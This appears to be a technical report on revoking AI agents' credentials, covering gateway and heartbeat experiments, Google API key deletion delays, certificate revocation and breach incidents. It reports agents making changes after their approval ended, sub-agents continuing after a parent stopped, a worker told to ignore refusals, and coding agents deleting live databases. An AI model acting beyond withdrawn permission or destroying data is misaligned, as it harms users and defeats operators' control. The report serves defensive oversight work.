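The gap between 31 and 344 is partly due to how the agent responded to refusals. It made about two more calls per run when the gateways denied them and about 19 when they didn't. The changes were also spread unevenly across the 18 runs, and in two of them the agent kept calling tools but altered nothing.

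This experiment is closer to real use than the replay, but it still tests only one model on one machine. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, so the results mostly describe an agent failing at its task. A more capable agent might make fewer calls and do more with each.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set up a gateway to receive alerts directly from a decoy server that no legitimate client had reason to use. When a client logged in to the decoy, a signed alert triggered a 15-minute block on that client at the gateway. The gateway refused the client within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the client held a valid token. A legitimate client then made 100 requests, all of which succeeded. The 303 milliseconds is a single measurement with scripted clients, so it does not establish a typical response time.

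Ghifiardi also tested the gateway with groups of agents, using two small models with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters. In one run, three agents used a planted key. The gateway blocked each on first use, refused their 58 later requests and did not block the other agents. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the planted one, and the gateway blocked it too. Fast blocking also cuts off legitimate agents quickly when they make this mistake, which is a good reason to make the first block temporary.

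### Agents that receive notice of a withdrawal

In these tests, the gateway decided whether a call went through. A cooperative agent might also stop by itself if told that its permission had ended. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models on 18 artificial tasks that each called for a lasting change on a local test service. The instructions allowed the change only while the agent's approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval ended or one of the conditions changed.

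The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task by making a change it no longer had permission to make. The service in these runs did not check permissions.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
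| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs. The runs it did answer may not be typical.

A notice helped every model, and the three strongest almost always obeyed it. The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never did. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the notice came too late because the model had already sent the final request together with an earlier one.

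Some software gives the model no chance to react. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, the model requests a change, a person approves it, and the program carries it out later without checking that the approval still applies. Santos-Grueiro altered the relevant facts between the request and the action. All 28 requested changes went ahead, although the approvals no longer covered them. When a separate program checked the approval just before each action, it refused all 28.

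A similar check worked in a coding test. Agents fixed a software bug and then published the result, but the approval for publishing to the live system ended after they had read it. Without a check at publication, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did. In 11 runs they used a test system for which they had separate permission, as their instructions allowed, and in the other run the agent stopped. The two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

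These models had clear instructions and nothing to gain by ignoring a notice, so the results don't show what a hijacked or misaligned agent would do. Such an agent might read the notice and continue, but the check at the service does not depend on its cooperation.

Even that check leaves a short gap if one service holds the approvals and another makes the changes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for one exact change. The reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the approval ends first, so its lifetime has to be short.

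A time limit can also be too short. When 16 workers shared one program, almost no changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, because the program took about a third of a second to use a reservation. When each worker had its own process and the workers changed different records, more than 95% of changes finished in time.

### Credentials that need a recent heartbeat

An operator who stops one agent may also have to stop others that it started. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. If the operator shuts down the parent agent, the sub-agents can continue until their tokens expire. Revoking the tokens would help only if every service that accepts them were notified.

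Deochake's scheme makes each sub-agent's credential depend on regular proof that its parent is still authorized:

1. The parent creates a key for each sub-agent and a credential tied to the parent's own signing key. The services that the sub-agents will use store the matching public key, with which they can check the parent's signatures.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that identifies the current ten-second interval. This is the heartbeat, and the parent sends it to its sub-agents.
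3. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs the number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that both signatures are genuine, and that the credential belongs to this parent. It needs only its own clock and the stored public key, so the check works even if the network connection to the issuer is down.

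When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. The sub-agents' last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and the services refuse the sub-agents' requests without having to be notified. The arrangement is a lease that the parent has to keep extending, except that any service can check the extension for itself.

Sub-agents lose access within *A* + *H* + *e* seconds of the parent stopping, where the parent signs a heartbeat every *H* seconds, services accept heartbeats up to *A* seconds old, and clocks may differ by *e* seconds. Deochake recommends a ten-second interval and uses a 30-second maximum age, which gives 40 seconds plus any clock error. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the operator stops the parent a moment later, that heartbeat works until 12:00:40, because services accept a heartbeat during its own interval and the next three.

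Deochake reports that 40 seconds is a 90-fold improvement over a one-hour token that no one revokes, but it is only a 7.5-fold improvement over the five-minute certificates in the same analysis. An ordinary 40-second token would give a similar limit while the issuer was reachable, but it would need constant renewal.

The tests with language models used GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, in a sandbox where agents reviewed code, queried databases and ran commands. In the first test, five workers kept running after their parent had stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that, which was within the calculated limit of 20 seconds. The workers made about four calls a second either way, so heartbeats reduced how long they could keep making calls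 without slowing them during that time.

In a second test, 49 agents formed a hierarchy of four levels. When the top agent stopped, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. In a third test, a worker received text telling it to ignore refusals and carry on. It kept trying, but the services refused all ten of its later attempts. A comparison system that relied only on guardrails, which are programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs, allowed 20 calls.

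The measured times mostly stayed within the limit. In a test without language models, a three-level hierarchy lost access after 8.16 seconds, just over the calculated limit of eight. Deochake counts this as a pass, and a small measurement delay could explain the excess.

The scheme leaves several threats to other defences:

- **Undetected misbehaviour.** A hijacked or misaligned parent keeps signing heartbeats until somebody stops it, so the 40 seconds come on top of the time to detection.
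- **Theft of the parent's signing key.** A thief could produce valid heartbeats after the parent had stopped. The operator would then have to tell every service to reject the key, which brings back the delivery problem. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware and assumes that nobody can extract it.
- **A compromised root authority.** Every credential in the hierarchy ultimately depends on this server.
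- **Slow clocks.** A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow may accept a sub-agent for 70 seconds instead of 40.

Stopping a single sub-agent is also less certain than stopping all of them. The parent signs one heartbeat for the whole group, so to stop one sub-agent it has to withhold the shared heartbeat from that sub-agent.

The protection can also block healthy agents when heartbeats fail to arrive. About 40 seconds of failed delivery stops the whole group, though occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Deochake suggests sending some heartbeats in advance, which reduced wrong refusals to 0.01%. But a sub-agent with three extra heartbeats could keep working for another 30 seconds after its parent stopped.

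Liu and colleagues simulated a simplified heartbeat scheme. It failed their requirements because it used too many messages and, like the expiring cache, left no record that a particular revocation had taken effect. Deochake's own tests ran on one workstation with at most 49 language-model agents, so they don't show how the scheme would perform across several data centres, where delays and clock errors are harder to control.

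### Work that outlasts its credential

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave coding agents temporary permission for one part of a task, such as editing a second file, and withdrew it when that part was finished. The system rejected all ten later attempts to use the old permissions, while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. However, a service that refuses an agent's next call may still be working on the previous one.

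The test handled the agent's requests one at a time. In a system that handles several at once, withdrawing a permission would stop new requests, but a request that had already passed the permission check could still take effect. To prevent this, the system would have to check again immediately before making the change.

The gap is wider when the remaining work belongs to another service. Zhu and Wang describe several ways in which an agent's authority can survive the credential it started with. The invoicing agent could leave three kinds of unfinished business:

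- **Queued jobs.** Scheduled payments can still go ahead, because the worker that makes them uses its own credential, not the agent's token.
- **Delegated credentials.** The agent uses its 15-minute token to obtain a month-long credential for a helper. Revoking the first token doesn't end the second unless the issuer has recorded the connection and acts on it.
- **Accepted operations.** The bank has approved a payment but not yet sent the money. It may complete the payment without checking the agent's permission again.

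Cancelling the task may not help either, because common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request. An acknowledgement means only that a server has received the request or tried to act on it. The work may already have moved elsewhere. Zhu and Wang cite tests of agent frameworks in which work continued after a cancellation or a timeout.

Their own method has two main steps. First, the issuer retires the agent's original permission and grants nothing new under it. Second, each service puts up a "fence", after which it refuses any action that relies on the retired permission, including actions from queues and helpers. The service must also account for everything it accepted before the fence.

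Messages between services need separate records. If an operator checked a queue just after it sent a job, and the worker just before the job arrived, both would be empty and the operator would wrongly conclude that no work was left. Zhu and Wang therefore give each transfer its own identifier and match every message sent with a record of what became of it.

Shutting down everything the agent started would be simpler, but it could stop legitimate work. If the worker also handles payroll under a separate permission, the payroll jobs should continue. The method allows this only if that permission is enough by itself and the service explicitly switches them to it.

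Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the method in 17 cases. The central comparison used a job that was already scheduled when the shutdown began. The job still took effect in both cases where the only safeguard was an acknowledged cancellation, and also when the issuer retired the permission but the service had no fence. When the issuer retired the permission and the service had a fence, the service rejected the job in both cases. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded the old permissions before the shutdown.

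All 17 outcomes matched the predictions, but the test involved no language model, outside service or real payment. Each "effect" was an entry in a local file. The cases show that the program follows its rules and that the fence is what stops the late job. The test did not measure how often agents leave such jobs behind, or establish whether existing payment and cloud services could support the method.

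Real services may be unable to supply the evidence the method requires. It returns "quiescent" if every listed service has accounted for its work, "not quiescent" if it finds work that could still go ahead, and "indeterminate" if information is missing. A missing answer never counts as a positive one, however long the wait. If the company's bank can neither report whether it still holds a scheduled payment nor block that payment, the verdict remains "indeterminate" long after the agent's last token has expired.

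## Revocation delays observed in cloud keys and web certificates

Liu and colleagues saw their gateways miss a revocation only after blocking a network connection. In Google's cloud, by contrast, deleted keys have kept working for many minutes during normal operation. Web browsers have had trouble detecting revoked certificates for more than 20 years, and the industry now relies increasingly on certificate expiry.

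### Deleted Google API keys

A Google API key is a string that a program sends with each request to services such as Google Maps or the Gemini language models. Standard keys do not expire, so an owner who finds a copy on a public page has to delete the key. According to Google's deletion dialog, a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon tested how long deleted keys keep working for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came nearly 8 minutes after deletion in the shortest trial and nearly 23 minutes in the longest, with a median of about 16 minutes.

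Access faded unevenly. One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Google checks keys on many servers, deletions reach those servers at different times, and the sender can't choose which server handles a request. A thief can try again after a refusal. Even if only 5% of requests succeed, a thief who sends five a second will succeed once every four seconds on average.

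Leon also ran five trials from machines in three Google regions at once. In the first minute of one trial, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole window, the median success rate was 22% in Asia and about 49% in the other two regions. Leon couldn't explain the gap from outside Google, because requests from a machine in Singapore don't necessarily go to servers in Singapore. A refusal in one location therefore doesn't show that a deleted key has stopped working for a thief elsewhere.

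Ten trials can't establish the longest possible delay. Leon kept the request rate low to spare Google's systems, and a thief who sent more requests might find a server even further behind. Leon advises owners to allow 30 minutes after deleting a key and to watch for successful requests with it during that time.

These delays are all revocation lag, because the keys had no expiry for a server to exceed. An expiry would have capped the lag if every server enforced it. Credentials that lasted 15 minutes would have cut the longest wait from 23 minutes to 15, and five-minute credentials would have ended access sooner than in the shortest of Leon's trials.

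Other Google credentials stop working much faster. Deleted keys for a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person, stopped working in about five seconds. A newer type of Gemini key took about a minute. Leon also cites a test in which deleted keys for Amazon's AWS cloud kept working for about four seconds. At ten calls a second, the invoicing agent could make 50 calls in five seconds and attempt 9,600 in 16 minutes.

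The five seconds apply only to the service account key. Programs often exchange such a key for an access token that lasts up to an hour, and a token obtained just before the deletion may outlast the key.

### What the owner of a deleted key can find out

According to Google Cloud's *Creating and managing API keys*, when a program requests a deletion, Google marks the key as deleted and then returns a reply containing "done": true. This corresponds to C0 in the six stages that Liu and colleagues define, where the issuer has recorded the revocation. The documentation says a marked key "can't be used" and mentions no delay. The owner receives no equivalent of the stage C4 receipts, which would show that every server had stopped accepting the key.

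Google's traffic graph still shows successful requests under the deleted key, so the owner can see whether somebody is using it. But the graph groups refused requests from all deleted keys under one label, so the owner can't tell whether they came from the thief or from a forgotten program that still has another deleted key.

The delay is a particular problem for operators who create a key for one task and delete it afterwards. Leon points out that they would have to wait 23 minutes after each deletion before they could rely on the key no longer working. If an agent finished its task in two minutes, its deleted key could remain usable for more than ten times as long as the task took.

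Google advises owners of a leaked Gemini key to start using a replacement before disabling the old one, which avoids downtime but leaves the leaked key usable for longer. If a team took 40 minutes to install the replacement and the old key then worked for another 23, a thief could use it for more than an hour after the team discovered the leak.

Google initially closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to mean that the delay was a known property of the system and not a security issue. TechNadu's *Google API Keys Remain Usable After Deletion for up to 23 Minutes* gives the full status as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but infeasibility is hard to reconcile with the five-second delay for service account keys. Aikido published the test on 21 May 2026, according to PPC Land. The next day, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its most urgent category. Neither Google nor Aikido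 seems to have announced a fix since.

Google has, however, been replacing standard keys for Gemini with "auth keys", which are tied to a service account. Google says it can quickly block these keys when its systems detect a leak, but it made the change mainly because of a different flaw. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) explains that nearly 3,000 keys, many of them created years earlier for services such as Maps, had gained access to Gemini without their owners noticing.

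According to a notice from Google, Gemini has refused standard keys with no usage restrictions since 19 June 2026. Google planned for Gemini to refuse all standard keys from September. It isn't clear whether this happened on time, because Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a vendor's guide updated in late November, mentions only the refusal of unrestricted keys. The cloud consultancy DoiT notes that Maps keys remain standard keys, and Leon found the same slow deletion with those.

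*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard for API keys with a much tighter target, under which every leaked credential should be "dead, or dying" within 60 seconds of its discovery. Google's standard keys were not dead within 60 seconds in any of the ten trials. They might still meet the target, since a key that some servers already reject is arguably dying. The target would be more useful if it limited how long dying may take.

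### Revocation lists and live checks for websites

When a browser connects securely to the shop's website, the shop's server presents a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certificate authority (CA) that a particular public key belongs to the shop's domain name. The server must also prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief can't use a copy of the certificate alone. But a thief who steals the private key and can intercept a user's traffic can pose as the shop until the certificate expires or the user's browser receives notice that the CA has revoked it.

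The older way of announcing revocations is a certificate revocation list (CRL). The CA regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates that have not yet expired. A browser or other client downloads the list and checks it for the certificate's serial number.

*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (Geoff Huston, APNIC, 2026) examines a revocation list of 1,562 certificates from Let's Encrypt, the largest CA. Let's Encrypt issued the list on 22 April 2026 and gave 1 May as the date of the next update. A client that downloaded the list on the first day could rely on it for nine days and miss any certificate revoked in the meantime. The update date works like a TTL. Accepting a revoked certificate during the nine days is revocation lag, while still relying on the old list on 2 May would be a lifetime override.

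Revocation lists grow with the number of revocations, and a client has to download hundreds of irrelevant entries to check one website. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids this by letting the client send the CA only the certificate's serial number. The CA returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", much as a token's issuer does when a gateway looks up the token.

OCSP replies also include how long a client may keep them, unlike the standard reply about a token, but CAs have chosen long periods. The reply in Huston's example was valid for seven days, so a client that had just stored a "good" reply could keep accepting a revoked certificate for a week. The CA may also prepare its replies in advance, so even a new query can return an old answer.

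### Clients that proceed without an answer

If the CA doesn't reply to an OCSP query, the client can refuse the connection or carry on. If clients refused, a failure of the CA's OCSP server would make every website with that CA's certificates unreachable, so many carry on, which is known as soft-fail. Soft-fail defeats the check when it matters most, because a thief needs to intercept traffic to use a stolen website key and can often block the OCSP query too. Alden (2025), in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*, writes that ignoring timeouts is equivalent to giving up on OCSP when an attacker can interfere with the network.

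Some clients don't query the CA for a certificate's revocation status. Huston tested whether browsers would connect to a site with a revoked certificate when only an OCSP query could reveal the revocation. Safari and Firefox made the query, but Chrome, the most widely used browser, did not. Chrome relies on a list that Google compiles from CAs' lists and reportedly trims to the revocations it considers important. Huston read that list with a public tool and found only 1,081 certificates, fewer than in the single Let's Encrypt list above.

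Coverage is worse outside browsers. Windows and macOS download revocation lists that all programs on the machine can share, but Linux has no shared lists. Alden reports that many Linux programs don't check for revocation. The download tool curl supports OCSP but leaves it off by default.

This affects agents because an agent's runtime is often an ordinary Linux program. Suppose a thief steals the payments service's private key and intercepts the company's traffic. If the gateway doesn't check for revocation, it will send its credential to the thief until the service's certificate expires, even if the CA revoked the certificate within minutes.

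Stapling removes the need for a separate query. The website's server fetches an OCSP reply about its own certificate and sends it to the browser along with the certificate. But a thief with a stolen key can leave the reply out, and a browser that doesn't require one will accept the certificate anyway. If the browser does require one, the server has to keep fetching fresh signed replies from the CA, each valid for a few days. Alden notes that this recreates how certificates already work. Huston concludes that the CA might as well issue certificates that last a few days.

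### The end of Let's Encrypt's OCSP service

In July 2024, Let's Encrypt announced its plan to abandon OCSP. *Intent to End OCSP Service* (Aas, 2024) gives privacy as the main reason, since each query reveals to the CA which website a particular visitor is using. The load was also heavy, at some 340 billion queries a month in early 2025, according to Huston.

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP server using the same logic as lowering a DNS TTL before moving a site to a new address. It first stopped putting the server's address in new certificates, then waited more than 90 days, until every certificate with that address had expired. It turned the server off on 6 August 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*) and now publishes revocations only in certificate revocation lists.

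Other CAs needed longer to end OCSP support. Google's CA postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because customers asked for more time to stop relying on OCSP, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

Revocation lists are coming back into use, and they are more practical than in the 1990s because browser makers now combine and compress them. Huston reports that a Mozilla technique called CRLite reduces 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data to a 1.3-megabyte filter, which a browser can store and check without contacting anyone. The browser still has to receive updates, so some delay remains.

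### Certificates that last 47 days

Revoking a six-day certificate achieves little if news of the revocation can take nine days to arrive. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, made this argument about 15 years ago in a passage that Huston quotes: "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it." Huston says he knows of nobody who has done this, but Alden had already reported in August 2025 that Let's Encrypt was offering six-day certificates to a limited number of domains.

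The industry as a whole is moving more slowly. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, voted in April 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime in stages. Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, reports that 25 of the 30 participating CAs voted in favour. The rules took effect on 16 May 2025, according to Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Results of Review Period*. DigiCert, a large CA, gives the following schedule:

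| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The limit in force in December 2026 is therefore 200 days. As with tokens, a shorter limit doesn't affect certificates already issued, so a 398-day certificate from early March 2026 remains valid until April 2027. Some CAs set their own limits slightly below the maximum. DigiCert's has been 199 days since 24 February 2026 and will drop to 99 on 1 March 2027. Let's Encrypt, whose certificates have usually lasted 90 days, announced that it would offer 45-day certificates from May 2026.

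The same ballot limits how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) sets out an eventual reduction from 398 days to 10. This limit adds to the limit on certificate lifetime, as the gateway's cache time adds to the token lifetime. Under the old rules, a CA could use a 398-day-old check to issue a certificate for another 398 days, so a browser could rely on evidence that was 796 days old. Under the final rules, the maximum is 57 days. Someone who sells a domain will therefore stop holding a valid certificate for it much sooner, even if nobody revokes the old one.

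### What the shorter lifetimes achieve

Huston doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 will improve security much, because attackers now do their damage within minutes or hours. The benefit depends on how the client checks certificates. The table uses the periods in Huston's examples to show how long a client might keep accepting a certificate after the CA has revoked it and published the revocation.

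| How the client checks | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| Stored OCSP reply | 7 days |
| Stored revocation list | 9 days |
| No revocation check, 200-day certificate | 200 days |
| No revocation check, 47-day certificate | 47 days |
| No revocation check, six-day certificate | 6 days |

The move to 47-day certificates mainly helps programs that never check revocation lists. A client that reads the lists usually gains nothing, because it learns about a revocation within nine days anyway. Shorter lifetimes also help when nobody has noticed a key theft, since the CA then has no reason to revoke the certificate. But Huston warns that a thief may use the stolen key to obtain a new certificate for their own key. The rightful owner then has to persuade the CA to revoke the new certificate too, and a quick thief could obtain another.

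The main operational objection to short-lived certificates is the extra work. An administrator could renew a 398-day certificate by hand once a year. A 47-day certificate needs at least eight renewals a year, so DigiCert calls automation essential. Ellie Kanning, a Linux user whom Alden interviewed, expects that many large companies outside the technology industry won't make the change. They will have little choice for public websites, because CAs must follow the new limits. But a company that runs a private CA for its internal servers can still choose its own certificate lifetimes, and an agent may use many internal servers.

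Kanning also points out that even a month is a long time if a key leaks just after the CA issues the certificate. This is an argument for six-day certificates, but very short lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. When Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026, sites with a valid certificate kept working, but new requests and renewals failed (mySites.guru, 2026). Most renewal programs replace a 90-day certificate after 60 days, so they had about 30 days to try again.

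If programs always renew with a third of the lifetime left, they have about 16 days to renew a 47-day certificate before it expires and two days for a six-day one, but would have only five minutes for the invoicing agent's 15-minute token. An outage of a few hours is a nuisance at a CA, but would stop the agent if it happened at the company's issuer.

### Publishing revocations in the DNS

*Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) rejects short-lived certificates as one of several "fragile hacks" and proposes a system called RevDNS. The paper also objects to how CAs have delivered OCSP replies, because one company, Akamai, served 62% of them. RevDNS would spread that work across the resolvers that already handle DNS lookups.

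The CA would publish the serial number of each revoked certificate as a DNS record signed with DNSSEC. To check whether a certificate had been revoked, a client would look up its serial number and receive either the record or a signed proof that no record existed.

These proofs are why the scheme could handle so many lookups. DNSSEC proves that a name doesn't exist by giving the names on either side of where it would be in the sorted list. Suppose the CA has revoked certificates 1000 and 5000 and none in between. When a client asks about 3000, the resolver obtains a proof that no certificate between 1000 and 5000 has been revoked. If another client then asks about 4000, the resolver can answer from the same proof without contacting the CA.

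The study examined 1.1 billion certificates and 5 million revocations. It found that resolvers could answer 99.8% of checks themselves, and that a CA the size of Let's Encrypt could cover 612 million certificates with 345 megabytes of DNS data. Because each resolver would act for many users, the CA would learn little about who was visiting which site.

The study also says that RevDNS preserves "real-time guarantees", but this can't be literally true of a cached answer. If the CA revokes certificate 4000 just after the resolver stores its proof, the resolver will keep reporting that the certificate hasn't been revoked until the proof's TTL runs out. With a one-hour TTL, the lag is at most an hour, a large improvement on nine days. A shorter TTL would reduce the lag further but send more queries to the CA.

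RevDNS also depends on resolvers obeying the TTL. Bhowmick and colleagues found that far more resolvers extended a one-minute TTL than a one-hour TTL, so a one-hour limit on revocation delay would be much more reliable in RevDNS than a one-minute limit. Those measurements used address records, and resolvers may treat proofs of absence differently.

A resolver that keeps a "not revoked" answer too long helps the thief, but keeping a "revoked" answer too long does no harm, because CAs never reverse a revocation and instead issue a new certificate with a new number. A resolver that served expired proofs during an outage would also help a thief who could knock the CA's DNS servers offline, though a client that checked the DNSSEC signatures would reject the proofs once the signatures expired.

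Putting revocation status in the DNS doesn't settle what a client should do if it receives no answer. A browser that carries on without a RevDNS answer would have the same weakness as one that ignores an OCSP timeout. Adoption is also uncertain. Huston writes that a 2017 proposal to deliver OCSP replies through the DNS made no progress at the IETF.

Huston would go further and put servers' public keys in the DNS, with no separate certificates. A client would have to fetch the key again when its TTL expired, and the owner could replace a stolen key by publishing a new one. Huston notes that a certificate's end date would work like a TTL if it meant that the client should fetch a new copy. TTLs are typically hours or days, so old keys would disappear much sooner than with 47-day certificates. But the owner would again depend on other people's resolvers to discard the old key on time.

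### Identity and permission

A website's certificate identifies a server but doesn't establish that the server is trustworthy or that its owner still controls the software. If an attacker breaks into an online shop's server and changes the payment page, the server can keep renewing its certificate automatically, because the shop still controls the domain. A hijacked agent whose runtime holds the correct secret can likewise keep renewing its credentials. Shorter certificate lifetimes therefore offer evidence about stolen keys but hardly any about hijacked or misaligned agents.

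Permissions also change more often than identities. The RevDNS data contained about one revocation for every 220 certificates, and a shop may keep its domain name for decades. An agent may need permission to pay one invoice and no longer need it a minute later. A lifetime that suits a domain name is far too long for that permission, and an operator will want to withdraw permissions for many reasons besides theft.

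In other respects, revocation should be easier for agents than for the web. A company usually knows where its gateways are and can notify them of a revocation directly, whereas a CA doesn't know which browsers have stored an old list and so can't notify them all. The privacy argument against OCSP is also weaker inside a company. An issuer that sees every lookup learns what the agents are doing, but the company probably wants to record that anyway. Privacy matters more when the gateway belongs to another organisation, which may not want the issuer to know when its customers' agents call.

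Soft-fail is the web revocation problem that applies most directly to agent gateways. For years, browsers that checked for revocation still accepted a certificate when the check got no answer, so they offered little protection against anyone who could block the query. An operator can test a gateway for the same fault by revoking a test token, disconnecting the gateway from the issuer, waiting for the cached decision to expire and then making a harmless call. The gateway should refuse that call.

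## Incidents with agent credentials and what a shorter lifetime would have changed

Companies and investigators have described four incidents in enough detail to ask what a shorter token lifetime would have changed. In two of them, a thief stole tokens from a supplier of AI tools. One supplier was Salesloft, whose AI chat agent, Drift, answers visitors on other companies' websites. The other was Context.ai, and the stolen token gave the thief a way into Vercel, a website hosting company.

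In the other two incidents, a coding agent deleted its user's live database, and no thief was involved. One user was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The other was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, who was testing an agent made by Replit.

| | Drift | Context.ai and Vercel | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Access and refresh tokens | Token for an employee's Google account | API token found in a file | The agent's normal database access |
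| Lifetime | Not stated | Not stated | "Long-lived" | Not stated |
| Who could renew it | Drift, and perhaps the thief | Not stated | Renewal not needed | Not stated |
| Misuse began | 8 August 2025 | March 2026 | 24 April 2026 | About 18 July 2025 |
| Someone noticed | 20 August 2025 | By 19 April 2026 | Within 10 minutes | Not stated |
| Access ended | 20 August for Salesforce, later elsewhere | Not stated | Not stated | When Replit separated its databases |

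None of the companies gives the exact lifetime of the credential involved, so any conclusion about what a five-minute or one-hour lifetime would have changed is inferred from the timeline.

### Seven visits to Cloudflare's customer records

Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held the tokens for these connections, so a break-in at Salesloft also exposed its customers' Salesforce accounts.

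According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's servers in Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

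One of the victims was the internet company Cloudflare, which published a log of the thief's actions to the second (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief first logged in on 12 August at 22:14:08 and requested a list of the available data one second later. Over the next few days, the thief counted records and looked up the limits on Salesforce requests. The main theft came on 17 August, when the thief logged in at 11:11:23, started a bulk export 33 seconds later and had the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18.

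The actions in the log fall into seven visits, all shorter than five minutes and separated by more than four hours. Whether access tokens lasted five minutes or an hour, a thief who could only copy them would have needed a new one for every visit. The thief would have had to return to Drift's servers six times, giving Salesloft more chances to notice.

But the thief may not have had to go back, because the stolen credentials included refresh tokens. The thief might also have needed Drift's client secret to use them. Salesloft doesn't say whether the thief had it, but there are two hints. Investigators found that the thief had copied secrets from environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. Salesloft also replaced its client keys, which it said prevented the thief from getting back in with OAuth tokens. If the thief did have the secret, shorter access tokens would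 only have added a renewal request before each visit, and the thief would still have had 12 days between the first misuse and the revocation.

Okta, which sells identity software, blames the breach on tokens that were still active months after Drift received them. It doesn't distinguish access tokens from refresh tokens, which often last that long by design. An end date on each customer's authorization might have helped more than shorter-lived access tokens. If customers had needed to approve Drift again every 30 days, connections unused since spring would have expired by August. But customers still using Drift would have renewed their approval, and an attacker inside Drift's servers could have copied the new tokens too.

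Faster revocation wouldn't have helped Cloudflare unless somebody had also noticed the theft sooner, because the export had finished three days before Salesloft acted. Other connections stayed open longer. The thief used a different set of Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts on 9 August, and Google revoked those tokens only after confirming the theft on 28 August. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

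Some customers lost more time because they didn't know that anything had been stolen. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that the breach affected it.

Short lifetimes would have been more useful for the credentials inside the stolen records. Larsen and colleagues found that the thief searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare's support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, probably because customers had pasted them in. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of these tokens and replaced them all. If they had lasted an hour, most would probably have expired before the thief read them, and nothing would have renewed the copies in old support cases.

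Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's known IP addresses would have worked better than expiry against the thief's logins. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses. The two addresses in Cloudflare's log were not Drift's, so this rule would have blocked all seven visits. To get around it, the thief would have had to send the requests through Drift's own servers.

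### A token copied before its server shut down

In June 2025, Context.ai released a workspace where AI agents helped make documents and could act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the workspace "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026).

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to malware that infected a Context.ai employee's computer around February 2026. In March, the intruder entered Context.ai's servers and copied users' tokens. Context.ai discovered the intrusion that month and shut down the servers. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens.

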